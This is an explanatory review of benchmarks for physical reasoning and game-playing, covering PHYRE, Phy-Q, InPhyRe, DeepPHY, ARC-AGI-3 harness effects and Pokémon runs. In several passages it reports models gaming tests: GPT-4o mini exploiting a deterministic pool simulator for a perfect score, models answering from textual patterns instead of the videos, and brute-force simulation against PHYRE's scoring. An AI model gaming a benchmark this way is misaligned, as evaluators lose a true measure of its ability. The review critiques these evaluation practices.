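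This keeps blind trial and error from scoring well, but it also penalises imprecision. Bakhtin and colleagues checked that every puzzle has a solution that still works if the ball is placed half a pixel off, in a scene the agent sees as 256 pixels wide. A player with the right idea can easily miss by more than that. Xue and colleagues object that PHYRE puzzles take several attempts even when the player knows what has to happen, so a middling score may reflect poor aim.

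### New puzzles and new types of puzzle

Each version of PHYRE has 25 types of puzzle, called templates. Each template contains 100 puzzles with the same goal and a similar layout but different object positions. Held-out puzzles can come from templates the agent trained on or from templates it has never seen, which demand much more generalisation. The table gives AUCCESS out of 100 for the 2019 agents.

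| Agent | One ball, known type | One ball, new type | Two balls, known type | Two balls, new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 13.7 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| DQN | 77.6 | 36.8 | 67.8 | 23.2 |
| DQN that keeps learning during the test | – | 56.2 | – | 39.6 |

This DQN, a version of the network known for playing Atari games, learned from 100,000 random placements per training puzzle to estimate whether a placement would succeed, without predicting how anything moves. In the test, it ranks 10,000 placements and tries the most promising ones. This works well when the test puzzle resembles the training puzzles, but the score falls by about half on new types of puzzle with one ball and by about two thirds on new types with two.

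Bakhtin and colleagues also tested an agent that never looks at the scene. It tries the placements that solved the most training puzzles, always in the same order, and it scored 18.5 on new types. Some of DQN's lead over random placement could therefore come from dropping balls in places that are often useful, so its score of 36.8 probably overstates what it understood about new types. The agent that scored 56.2 updates itself after each test puzzle, so a "new" type becomes familiar as the test goes on.

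Scores on new puzzle types also varied widely depending on which templates were held back for testing, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points, compared with 1.1 for known types. A likely reason, according to Xue and colleagues, is that the training puzzles may not teach the physical principle that a test puzzle needs, so an agent may do badly because of an unlucky split. They also list PHYRE among the tests without human results, so its scores can't be compared with human performance. The two-ball version might have been a more demanding measure, but *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, a 2023 survey, found that it had received little attention.

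### Phy-Q: Angry Birds levels with a known solution

Phy-Q addresses both problems using a research copy of Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. Its levels are based on 15 physical scenarios, each with its own rule for success. In the rolling scenario, the player has to roll a round object into the pig. Other scenarios require bouncing a bird off a platform, hitting the block that holds up a structure, or leaving the most tempting target until later because hitting it first makes the level unsolvable. Phy-Q has 75 templates, with 100 levels each.

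To reduce the need for dexterity, the designers provided a program that calculates the bird's path and made levels that a player can solve by aiming at the right object, without having to hit an exact point. To test generalisation, they trained an agent on some templates from a scenario and tested it on others from the same scenario, so the rule stayed the same but the layout was new.

Learning agents that received a list of objects passed about 33 per cent of new levels from known templates, and those that received screenshots passed about 24 per cent. On new templates, their pass rates fell to between 9 and 14 per cent. Three past winners of an annual Angry Birds competition for AI, which follow hand-written rules, passed only 14 or 15 per cent of the levels from known templates, but they passed nearly twice as many levels from new templates as the learning agents did. The learning agents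 had apparently learned what worked in particular layouts instead of the rule the layouts shared.

Human volunteers who were not experienced players passed almost every level within five attempts. They needed 1.86 attempts on average and thought for about 24 seconds per level. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the learning agents, which had only one attempt at each test level, but people needed so few attempts that the extra ones can't explain most of the gap.

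Xue and colleagues turned the results on new templates into a score modelled on IQ:

Z = average of (agent's pass rate − human pass rate) / human standard deviation

Phy-Q = 100 + 100 · Z / |Z of the random agent|

The score is an average over 13 scenarios, scaled so that people score 100 and an agent that shoots at random scores 0. The best agent, Bambirds, scored 14. The average leaves out two scenarios in which a direct hit on the pig is enough, because Pig Shooter, an agent that simply fires at the pigs, did extremely well on them. It scored −2 on the other 13. Pig Shooter is a useful control because any level it passes can be passed without physical reasoning.

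The weighting affects the ranking. Eagle's Wing passed 11.4 per cent of levels in the 13 scenarios and Bambirds 10.2 per cent, yet Eagle's Wing scored only 12. Dividing by the human standard deviation gives more weight to scenarios where people's results are close together. Much of the hand-written agents' success also comes from their developers' work. Eagle's Wing and Datalab, another former champion, had the highest pass rates in the rolling scenario, but both contain a hand-written rule for rolling round objects, so those results are better evidence that the developers understand physics than that the agents do.

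### How people solve Virtual Tools

*Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019) examines how people solve such puzzles so quickly. In each level of the paper's game, Virtual Tools, the player is given three objects of different shapes and places one in the scene to get a red object into a green area. As in PHYRE, the player has one action per attempt and can try again after a failure.

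In the Virtual Tools study, 94 people recruited online each played 14 of 20 levels. On average, they solved 81 per cent of the levels and made 4.5 attempts per level. Success rates ranged from 31 per cent on the hardest level to 100 per cent on the easiest. Many people's attempts followed a plan. In a level with a see-saw, for example, one player realised on the second attempt that the platform needed support, then tried different ways of propping it up. Twelve of the levels came in pairs that differed only in a small detail. In every pair, people needed a different number of attempts for the two levels, so they were evidently responding to the particular scene and not just repeating a general habit.

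To explain this, Allen and colleagues built a model called "Sample, Simulate, Update". It begins by picking a movable object in the scene and considering placing a tool somewhere above or below it. It then imagines the result by running a physics engine four times, with random errors added to the collisions because people's own predictions of collisions are imprecise. The model judges an imagined action by how much difference it makes:

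reward = 1 − (closest distance to the goal with the tool) / (closest distance without it)

If the red ball would come within 100 units of the green area without the tool and comes within 20 with it, the reward is 0.8. The model acts when the average reward is high enough. If five options in a row score too low, it tries the best one so far. It learns from simulated and real results, and shifts its next options towards places that worked well.

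The model needed 4.24 attempts per level, close to the human average, and the levels that were hard for people tended to be hard for the model too. Its results correlated with people's at 0.71 for the number of attempts and 0.86 for the share solved. Removing any of its three parts made the match significantly worse. The model also predicted the results of 50 new people on ten new levels without any adjustment, although the updating step no longer made a reliable difference on those levels.

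A DQN that had practised on 4,500 randomly generated levels did barely better than chance. It had far more experience of the game than any human player, but could not use that experience to predict the effects of an action in an unfamiliar scene. The simulation model had a great advantage because Allen and colleagues gave it a working physics engine from the start. Its success shows that rough simulation and a few sensible guesses are enough to play much as people do, but leaves open whether a machine can learn the physics by itself.

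The model also handles some levels differently from people. In one level, a tool fits closely into a hole. Many people notice this at once, but the model solves the level only 10 per cent of the time because it has to find the fit by simulation. It does similarly badly when a level requires an intermediate goal, such as getting a ball over a barrier before it can hit anything useful.

### Brute force with a copy of the simulator

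PHYRE's score counts only the attempts that an agent submits, so an agent with a perfect copy of the simulator could privately test thousands of placements, submit one that works, and score near 100. Bakhtin and colleagues designed the one-ball puzzles so that random placement succeeds within 10,000 attempts on average, which is a small number for a computer. Such a search would be an extreme form of imagining the result of an action, which may count as physical reasoning.

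PHYRE's creators foresaw brute-force search with the simulator in 2019 and discouraged it as contrary to the spirit of the benchmark, along with methods that rely heavily on hand-written rules specific to PHYRE. But they also recommended that agents learn to predict what the simulator will do, so they did not object to simulation itself. Brute force relies on thousands of exact simulations, while the Virtual Tools model runs at most about 20 imprecise ones before each attempt. An agent that searches by brute force may be unable to tell which placements are worth trying, and its solutions may depend on details of one simulator, much as box surfing did in hide-and-seek.

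Bakhtin and colleagues thought that training a neural network to copy the simulator exactly would be difficult. Current language models can instead try to write a simulator as a program. *WorldSolver* (October 2026), a benchmark, gives seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, up to 30 minutes to write a simulator for physical events such as the flow around an obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol then judges frames from each video, including those from its own simulators. A simulation can look right and still be too inaccurate to predict a chain of collisions, but PHYRE's rigid balls and bars are much simpler to simulate than a flowing liquid. Anyone who tests a language model on PHYRE should therefore report whether it could run code and how many simulations it ran before each attempt.

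### InPhyRe: collisions that break familiar laws

Changing the laws of physics tests whether a system can adapt or has only learned how one world behaves. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) did this in *InPhyRe Discovers* with multiple-choice questions about simulated collisions. In one scenario, a moving object hits a stationary one of equal mass and carries on at the same speed instead of stopping. In another, an object bounces off a wall with more sideways speed along the wall than it had before. The model sees a few examples of such collisions, then the first frame of a new one, and has to predict what will happen. A matching set of questions follows the normal laws.

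Models that relied on ordinary physics would do well on the normal set and badly on the altered one. GPT-4.1 Mini showed this pattern in the equal-mass scenario, scoring 74 per cent on the normal questions and 5 per cent on the altered ones. Guessing among the four options would score about 25 per cent, so the model was probably applying the usual law despite the examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 98 per cent in the altered wall scenario, but 11 per cent when only red objects could pass through others.

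Models could score well on the altered questions without learning the new law from the videos. Each example came with a question and its answer. When Sreekumar and Boddeti replaced the videos with frames from unrelated ones, the accuracy of 13 open models changed by less than one percentage point in 87 per cent of cases. The models must have been picking up the pattern in the written answers. When the examples contained videos without the correct answers, nearly all the models did much worse.

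Ten people watched example videos with no text, only one for most scenarios, and scored above 90 per cent in many of the scenarios. They had more trouble when only red objects broke the law. Each person answered one question per scenario, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that people can learn an impossible law by watching it once.

InPhyRe does not require the model to act. A comparable test for PHYRE would weaken gravity and let the agent watch its first attempts fail. An agent that had only learned where to put the ball under normal gravity would keep missing, while one that could revise its expectations should recover within a few attempts. *NovPhy* (2023) similarly criticizes PHYRE and Phy-Q for not focusing on the unfamiliar situations an agent would often meet in the real world.

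### Language models on interactive puzzles in 2025 and 2026

*DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, August 2025) tested 17 vision-language models on six sets of interactive physics tasks, with no special training for the tasks. To make actions easier to express, the harness divided the PHYRE scene into 25 squares and offered five ball sizes, giving 125 possible actions. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in four of the six sets. In I-PHYRE, the player removes blocks at chosen moments so that a ball falls out of the scene.

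| Puzzle | Attempts | Random actions | Best model | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | 10 | 7.6 | 23.1 (o3) | – |
| I-PHYRE | 10 | 62.5 | 81.7 (o3) | – |
| Pool | 15 | 48.0 | 100.0 (GPT-4o mini) | 100.0 |
| Angry Birds | One per bird | 17.6 | 41.2 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 64.7 |

Random actions solve 62.5 per cent of I-PHYRE puzzles within ten attempts, because each puzzle has only a few blocks to remove, so a score of 82 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. On the first attempt, o3 solved 39 per cent and random actions 20.5 per cent, which is a clearer sign of planning. On PHYRE, o3 solved only 2.9 per cent at the first attempt. Random actions needed about 50 attempts per puzzle, in five runs of ten, to solve as many as o3 did in ten.

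GPT-4o mini got its perfect score at pool by exploiting the simulator. It kept hitting the ball as hard as possible along the most direct path to a pocket, and because the simulator is deterministic, a shot that worked once always worked. Xu and colleagues call the score misleading, and found that none of the models' plans used spin or accounted for where the white ball would stop.

o3 scored lower on PHYRE than the 34.5 per cent that DQN achieved within ten attempts on new types of puzzle in 2019. But DQN had trained on the simulator and could choose from 10,000 placements. The coarse grid may also make some puzzles unsolvable for the language models, since PHYRE guarantees a solution only when the player can put the ball anywhere. Random placement solved about 7 per cent of puzzles within ten attempts in both studies, so the grid does not seem to have made them much harder overall.

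Some low scores had more to do with the prompt than with the model's understanding of physics. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 2.5 per cent of PHYRE puzzles, well below random play, but 12.9 per cent when it also had to predict what its action would do. Asking for a prediction slightly lowered o3's score, to 21.4 per cent, and Xu and colleagues found that it made most models perform worse. They conclude that the models can describe physical events but cannot turn the descriptions into precise actions.

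In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) found that models struggle partly because they have trouble seeing what went wrong. After a failed attempt, a model normally gets pictures of the result. Memery and Subr instead gave it the picture of the starting scene and a written list of events, such as a bounce or a collision between two named objects. Programs extracted these events from the simulator's records. With ten attempts per puzzle, the scores of Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, rose as follows.

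| Feedback | PHYRE | I-PHYRE | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 13.2 | 45.4 | 49.4 |
| Events that people chose to label | 22.2 | 55.5 | 86.5 |
| Events that a language model chose to label | 22.7 | 51.6 | 87.4 |

The model's grasp of physics was the same in all three rows, so its score with pictures alone understated what it could do when given a clear account of its mistakes. PHYRE remained hard even with that help. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Xu and colleagues, because the PHYRE grid was finer, with 64 squares and three sizes of ball, and the pool players had 10 attempts instead of 15.

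The models in the 2025 study are more than a year old, but *WorldLeague* (November 2026), a harder test, suggests that newer models still have difficulty acting precisely on objects. It has models handle objects in a simulated world and counts a task as solved only if every goal and constraint is met. In one set of runs, Gemini solved 1 of 60 tasks. Separate scores for the parts of each task help show where the models fail. In a group of three rearrangement tasks, they moved the selected object to its destination in all 24 episodes but produced the requested arrangement in only one.

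## ARC-AGI-3 and Pokémon: how the harness changes a language model's score

In September 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games. The harnesses differed mainly in how much of its earlier reasoning the model could still see when it chose its next move.

A model's score on physics puzzles can also change with the wording of the prompt or the form of the feedback. The effect is larger in ARC-AGI-3 because each game takes many moves, and a model that forgets what it has learned about a game has to learn it again.

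### Games with no instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It has 135 games, each divided into levels, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), names four abilities it wanted to test. The player has to explore, because a game reveals its rules only in response to actions. The player also has to use what it sees to build a model that predicts what each action will do. It has to work out what counts as winning. Finally, it has to plan a series of moves and correct the plan when something unexpected happens.

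The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can use at most five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

The designers also limited what a player needs to know beforehand. The games rely on players knowing that objects persist and collide, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals of their own. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green meaning "go", so most of what a language model has learned from text is useless. To check that two games were different enough, the foundation tested whether one program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

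The first level of each game is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but the foundation allowed a higher success rate on the first level. In the game ls20, random play solves the first level about once in 355 tries.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test companies' models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. It deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones because models appeared to have prior knowledge of its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In those tests, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one into the other. The model receives the grids as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green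 and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test.

The foundation concluded that models had probably trained on a great many similar tasks, whether or not their developers intended it. Keeping the test tasks secret does little good if a model has already practised on so many like them.

### Scoring by the number of moves

A player of ARC-AGI-3 spends some moves finding out how a game works and others winning it, and the score counts both. For each level l, it compares the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

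S(l) = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An unfinished level scores 0. If the human baseline for a level is 30 actions and the agent takes 40, the agent scores (30 / 40)², or about 56 per cent. It would score 75 per cent without the square, which the foundation added to penalise trial and error more heavily. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. The cap of 1.15 limits how much an agent can gain from an unintended short cut. The report's formula also squares the cap, which would allow 132 per cent, but its text gives 115 per cent as the maximum.

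Later levels count for more. In the report's example of a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15:

E = min(C, Σ l · S(l) / 15)

Here C is the share of the total weight that belongs to the levels the agent finished. If the level in the example above were the fourth, it would add 4/15 of 56 per cent, or 15 points out of 100, to the score for the game. An agent that finishes only the first four of the five levels cannot score more than 10/15, or 67 per cent, however fast it is. The final result is the average over all the games. Actual games are often longer than the example. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent for these games, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven each.

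To set the human baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. For each level, it ranked the people who finished from the fewest actions to the most and took the upper median, which is the third person out of four or five. A game qualified if at least two of the ten people finished all its levels. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that every game met this standard, and a typical person would not solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

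An agent can also get a perfect score without matching the baseline on every level. If it earns 115 per cent on each of the first four levels of a five-level game, it needs only 70 per cent on the last to get 100 for the game. It can then take about 20 per cent more actions than the baseline on that level.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score counts only actions in the game, so a model can think for as long as it likes before each one without lowering its score. It could test hundreds of moves in its reasoning, much as an agent with a copy of PHYRE's simulator could test placements without having them counted. People can do this too, but not at such length.

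To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. This hardly affects the score, because a level finished on the last permitted action would earn only 4 per cent.

### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the semi-private games, 0.5 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2 and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.1. A model could earn 0.5 per cent under the five-level weights by finishing the first level of about four games as efficiently as people and failing every other level.

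The models received only a few sentences of instructions: they were playing a game, they should try to win, and their whole reply would be carried over to the next turn. A model could therefore leave notes for itself in its reply.

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent, and the news site The Decoder reported a score of 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that model's scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features built by the model's developer to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

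| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra cost less to run when it did more reasoning, because it solved the games in fewer actions. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

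The two headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different levels of effort. The gap between the harnesses is 45 points at high effort and 36 at maximum effort. The differences within the Provider Adapter column may be due to chance, since ARC Prize runs each test only once. They may also explain why, as Fortune (2026) reported, a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6 per cent but the published version gave 99.99. The first number matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, and the second is close to its result at high effort.

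In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the Standard harness and 100 per cent with the adapter, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the Standard harness the same month, according to another Mowshowitz post, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

The newest results come from the competition, where entrants must run their systems on limited hardware without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent, in results released on 4 December. The same team had won a small preview contest in 2025 with 12.58 per cent.

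Comparing scores from different sets of games is risky, because it's unclear which set is harder. The March report describes the public games as much easier than the hidden ones. In its current testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set and expects systems to do worse on them. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games, with 13.3 per cent against 7.8, but one model's scores aren't enough to show which set is harder.

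### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI found Sol's score of 7.8 per cent hard to believe, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the failure to two features of the official harness.

Sol writes private reasoning before it replies. The harness deleted this reasoning after every action, so Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans and guesses that had led to them. It had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so in a long game Sol lost the record of its early experiments. Each picture of the game is sent as text and has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 pictures would fit, even at one character per cell.

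OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent while it produced about a sixth as much text, so the improvement can't have come from thinking more. OpenAI's explanation is that Sol no longer had to work out the same things repeatedly.

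OpenAI had an interest in the result because it tested its own model and recommends an interface that it sells. ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed the same effect on games that OpenAI did not control. The published comparison changes both settings at once, so it does not show how many of the 25 points came from each. Even the higher score was below the 48 per cent that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester, so the harness accounted for only part of Sol's difficulty.

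### The case for a fixed harness and the case against

The foundation's main argument for testing every model in the same way is that a harness can contain a great deal of human thought. Its designers can write in strategies for the games or choose exactly the tools the games require. A high score then partly measures how clever the designers were. People solve the games the first time they see them, without being given strategies or tools, and the foundation argued in March that a truly general AI system should not need special help either. A fixed harness also makes models easier to compare, because companies can't gain an advantage by supplying better software.

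OpenAI objects that treating all models identically can put some of them at a disadvantage. Its models learn to play and to use tools with their earlier reasoning in view, and they work that way for customers. If a harness deletes that reasoning, the score reflects forgetting caused by the test itself. The human testers could remember their earlier thinking from one key press to the next, so the human baseline does not include this difficulty.

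The Standard harness rewards models that keep good notes. A model that can carry forward whatever it writes in its reply could record which rules it has confirmed and what it plans to try next. This is a real ability, and people who work on long projects need it too, but it is not one of the four that ARC-AGI-3 was designed to test. A low score with the Standard harness may therefore reflect poor note-taking rather than weakness in those four abilities, just as an Animal-AI agent may fail to reach food because it cannot steer.

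Astra's results suggest that memory was the larger problem for Astra. It scored 98.4 per cent at medium effort with its reasoning preserved, but only 62.7 per cent at maximum effort when its reasoning was not preserved. If the games had been too hard for Astra to understand, preserving its reasoning should not have helped so much.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point about Sol. According to The Decoder, he considers general settings fair if they were "not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are available to all customers. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but thought this was acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels them separately.

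The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, and the adapter score is better evidence of what a model can do in normal use. A reader who compares Sol's Standard score of 7.8 per cent with Astra's adapter score of 99.9 per cent will credit the new model with an improvement that came partly from the harness. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes a similar complaint about the 99.9 per cent, but its title goes too far, because no harness had brought earlier models anywhere near that score in ARC Prize's tests.

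The ranking of models may also depend on the harness. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points on the Standard harness. Fable may be better at unfamiliar games, or it may just write better notes. A run that preserves Fable's reasoning would help tell which.

### Harnesses built for these games

Preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games. Other harnesses do much more. Before the launch, a team at Duke University built one around three public games. It let the model write and run Python code to search its record of past moves for what it needed. The foundation then tried this harness on the other public games, which the team had not seen. In a version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. In BP35, it scored 0 per cent with and without the harness.

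The foundation drew two conclusions from this. One was that specially built harnesses are a poor measure of progress, because their success does not carry over to unfamiliar games. The example only partly supports this, since TR87 was unfamiliar to the team and the harness worked extremely well there. It does show that a harness can help enormously in one game and not at all in another, so an average over a few games could be very misleading.

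The other conclusion was that models have no serious trouble perceiving the games as text, since Opus 4.6 could play TR87 in that format. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* takes the opposite view, that perception matters more than planning for scores on ARC-AGI-3. A model reading text has to find, among 4,096 symbols, the shapes that a person sees in colour on a screen. The Duke result does not rule out this view, because the model could process the grids with code, which may have helped it find the shapes.

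A single score can't settle such questions, because a player needs all four of the intended abilities at once. For example, an agent that never works out the goal can't show that it can plan. A useful control task would give the agent the rules and the goal in writing. If the agent still failed, the problem would probably be in planning or in reading the grid.

The competition allows specially built harnesses. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to run on a single graphics card. The agent tests its guesses about a game in short bursts of moves. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs, which it can consult after the earlier conversation is gone. Frieder attributes the result to a combination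 of many design and training choices. The score is good evidence about the whole system, but it doesn't show how well the model would do without the files and the instructions for using them.

Researchers can find out what each part of a harness contributes by changing the parts while keeping the model the same. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) does this on the 25 public games with four versions of an agent, two OpenAI models and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 16 combinations. A feature that helps both models at both levels is probably useful in general, whereas a feature that helps only one model may be making up for a particular weakness. OpenAI's July experiment used only Sol, so it was not clear that the effect extended to other models until the later results with Astra.

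### Pokémon: a long game that everyone has written about

Pokémon Red, a role-playing game from the 1990s, is very different from ARC-AGI-3. The player explores a large region, catches and trains creatures, and wins a series of battles to reach the Hall of Fame, which takes a person many hours. Fans have published maps, lists of every creature's strengths and complete instructions for finishing the game. Testers usually report whether the system finished or how far it got, so a system can waste thousands of moves and still succeed.

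These differences can greatly affect a model's results. GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, but scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI emphasised the role of the harness, but the tests also differ in how much the model could know beforehand and whether they penalise wasted moves.

A long game also gives the harness thousands of chances to help. In September 2026, a developer reported that an AI system called Jev had finished Pokémon Red in under a week. Jev is a decision model, which chooses between options, rather than a language model. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) contrasts this in its headline with chatbots that had stalled for months, but adds that Claude Opus 5 coached Jev through its dead ends. Such a run is easiest to interpret by listing the parts of the task and who or what did each one.

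| Part of the task | Who did it in Jev's run |
|---|---|
| Finding out where the character is and what is happening | The harness, by reading the game's memory |
| Working out what the player could do next | The harness, by listing the options |
| Choosing an option | Jev |
| Finding the way to a chosen place | The harness, by calculating a path |
| Getting out of dead ends | Claude Opus 5, by coaching Jev |

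Jev's success is therefore evidence that it can choose well from a list, at least with a coach, but not that it can read a screen or find its way around a map. Comparing Jev with chatbots is also unfair to any chatbot that had to do these things itself.

Even Jev's part of the work is hard to judge without knowing more about the lists it chose from. Choosing is easy if a list has three sensible options and much harder if it has 30 and most of them don't advance the game. The simplest check would be to replace Jev with a program that picks at random from the same lists, with the same coach. If that program also reached the Hall of Fame, though more slowly, Jev's success would be mostly due to the harness and the coach. Running Jev without the coach would show how often it gets stuck, and having Claude Opus 5 make all the choices would show whether Jev added anything.

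Karten's *Continual Harness* describes runs of Pokémon Red and Emerald with much less help. The system started with no memories, no ready-made tools and nothing designed for either game. The harness let a foundation model store memories, write reusable procedures, hand parts of the task to subagents and revise its own instructions as it played. The system reached early and middle stages of the games.

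This is much less progress than Jev made, but the model was responsible for more of it. For example, any route the system found came from procedures the model had written during the game. The two runs used different models, so the gap between them does not measure how much Jev's harness helped. Measuring that would require running one of the models with both harnesses.

Sol's run of FireRed falls somewhere in between. OpenAI describes the harness as vision-only, so Sol had to work out what was happening from pictures of the game, without the help in the first row of the table. That description doesn't cover who kept the notes or whether a program helped with routes, so the other rows still need filling in.

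### Knowledge from walkthroughs

A language model may have learned a good deal about Pokémon from fan guides in its training data, such as the order in which to visit the towns or which attacks work well against Rock-type Pokémon (water attacks, for example). Changing the harness will not remove this knowledge.

Whether help from a guide spoils the test depends on what the test is meant to measure. People use guides too, and following a plan through many hours of play still requires memory and persistence, so finishing Pokémon is reasonable evidence of both. It is weak evidence that a model can discover the rules and goals of an unfamiliar world, which ARC-AGI-3 was built to measure.

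Jev, which is not a language model, probably had no such guides to draw on, but it could have benefited from prior knowledge through Claude Opus 5 or the developer. Claude Opus 5's advice may have been based on memorized walkthroughs, and the developer may have used knowledge of the game to decide which options to list. A tester who wants to exclude prior knowledge has to consider every person and model that contributed to the run.

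Researchers could measure how much a model benefits from remembered guides by changing the game, as they have done with Atari. A modified version of Pokémon Red could move the towns, rename the creatures and change which attacks work against which creatures, so that those guides would no longer help.

Another way is to use a game released after the model's training data ends. OpenAI mentions that Sol won a randomised daily challenge in one such game, the card game Slay the Spire 2. Sol can't have read a walkthrough of that challenge, but it could have read about the first Slay the Spire, and a sequel usually keeps many of the original rules. The win is therefore better evidence of adapting familiar knowledge than of learning a game from nothing.

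## AI GameStore: a hundred rebuilt popular games

AI GameStore, which Ying and colleagues presented in February 2026, tests models on simplified copies of a hundred popular games. The copies are new programs, and most are private. They are less familiar to a language model than Pokémon, for which it can draw on fan guides, but more familiar than the games invented for ARC-AGI-3, for which no guides exist. The best of seven models from 2025 scored 8.5 on a scale where 100 is the median human result.

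### The argument for popular games

Ying and colleagues would ideally sample from all the games that people could devise and enjoy, which they call the Multiverse of Human Games. They argue that these games together exercise nearly every human skill, which assumes that play prepares people for life. As evidence that it does, they mention that children constantly make up goals and rules, such as avoiding certain patterns in the pavement on a walk, and that primates, crows and whales play too. Some studies also link video games to better attention and spatial ability.

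This evidence supports the idea that games exercise useful abilities in people, but it is weaker for machines, which can earn the same points in other ways. A person who gets better at Pong by judging the path of the ball may also get better at catching. An Atari agent can score by watching the opponent's paddle instead, which teaches it nothing about catching.

Popularity is also only a rough guide to what matters in life. People often play phone games to pass the time, and chart rankings depend partly on advertising. Few of these games require skills like those needed to settle a quarrel or look after a sick relative.

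Game designers also take for granted abilities that nearly everyone has. In a 2026 paper quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, Julian Togelius and colleagues at New York University call well-designed games "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". A machine may therefore lose a puzzle game because it can't make out the pieces, even though the designer never thought of seeing them as part of the puzzle.

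### From 7,500 chart entries to 100 games

Ying and colleagues began with the top 100 games in each of five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, or 7,500 entries, presumably with many repeats. They added 500 independent games from Steam, an online shop for computer games. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored each game's suitability. A suitable game took only a few minutes to play, produced a measurable result, worked as a simple browser program and, unlike poker, needed no specialised knowledge. This left 100 games.

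Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a new version of each game from a description. An automatic script tried various actions to find faults, which the model repaired. A researcher then played the game and typed complaints, and the model revised the code until the researcher found the game playable and reasonably engaging. This took an average of 4.7 rounds, and the whole process lasted about half an hour per game. The player can also ask for new rules, which turns one game into several.

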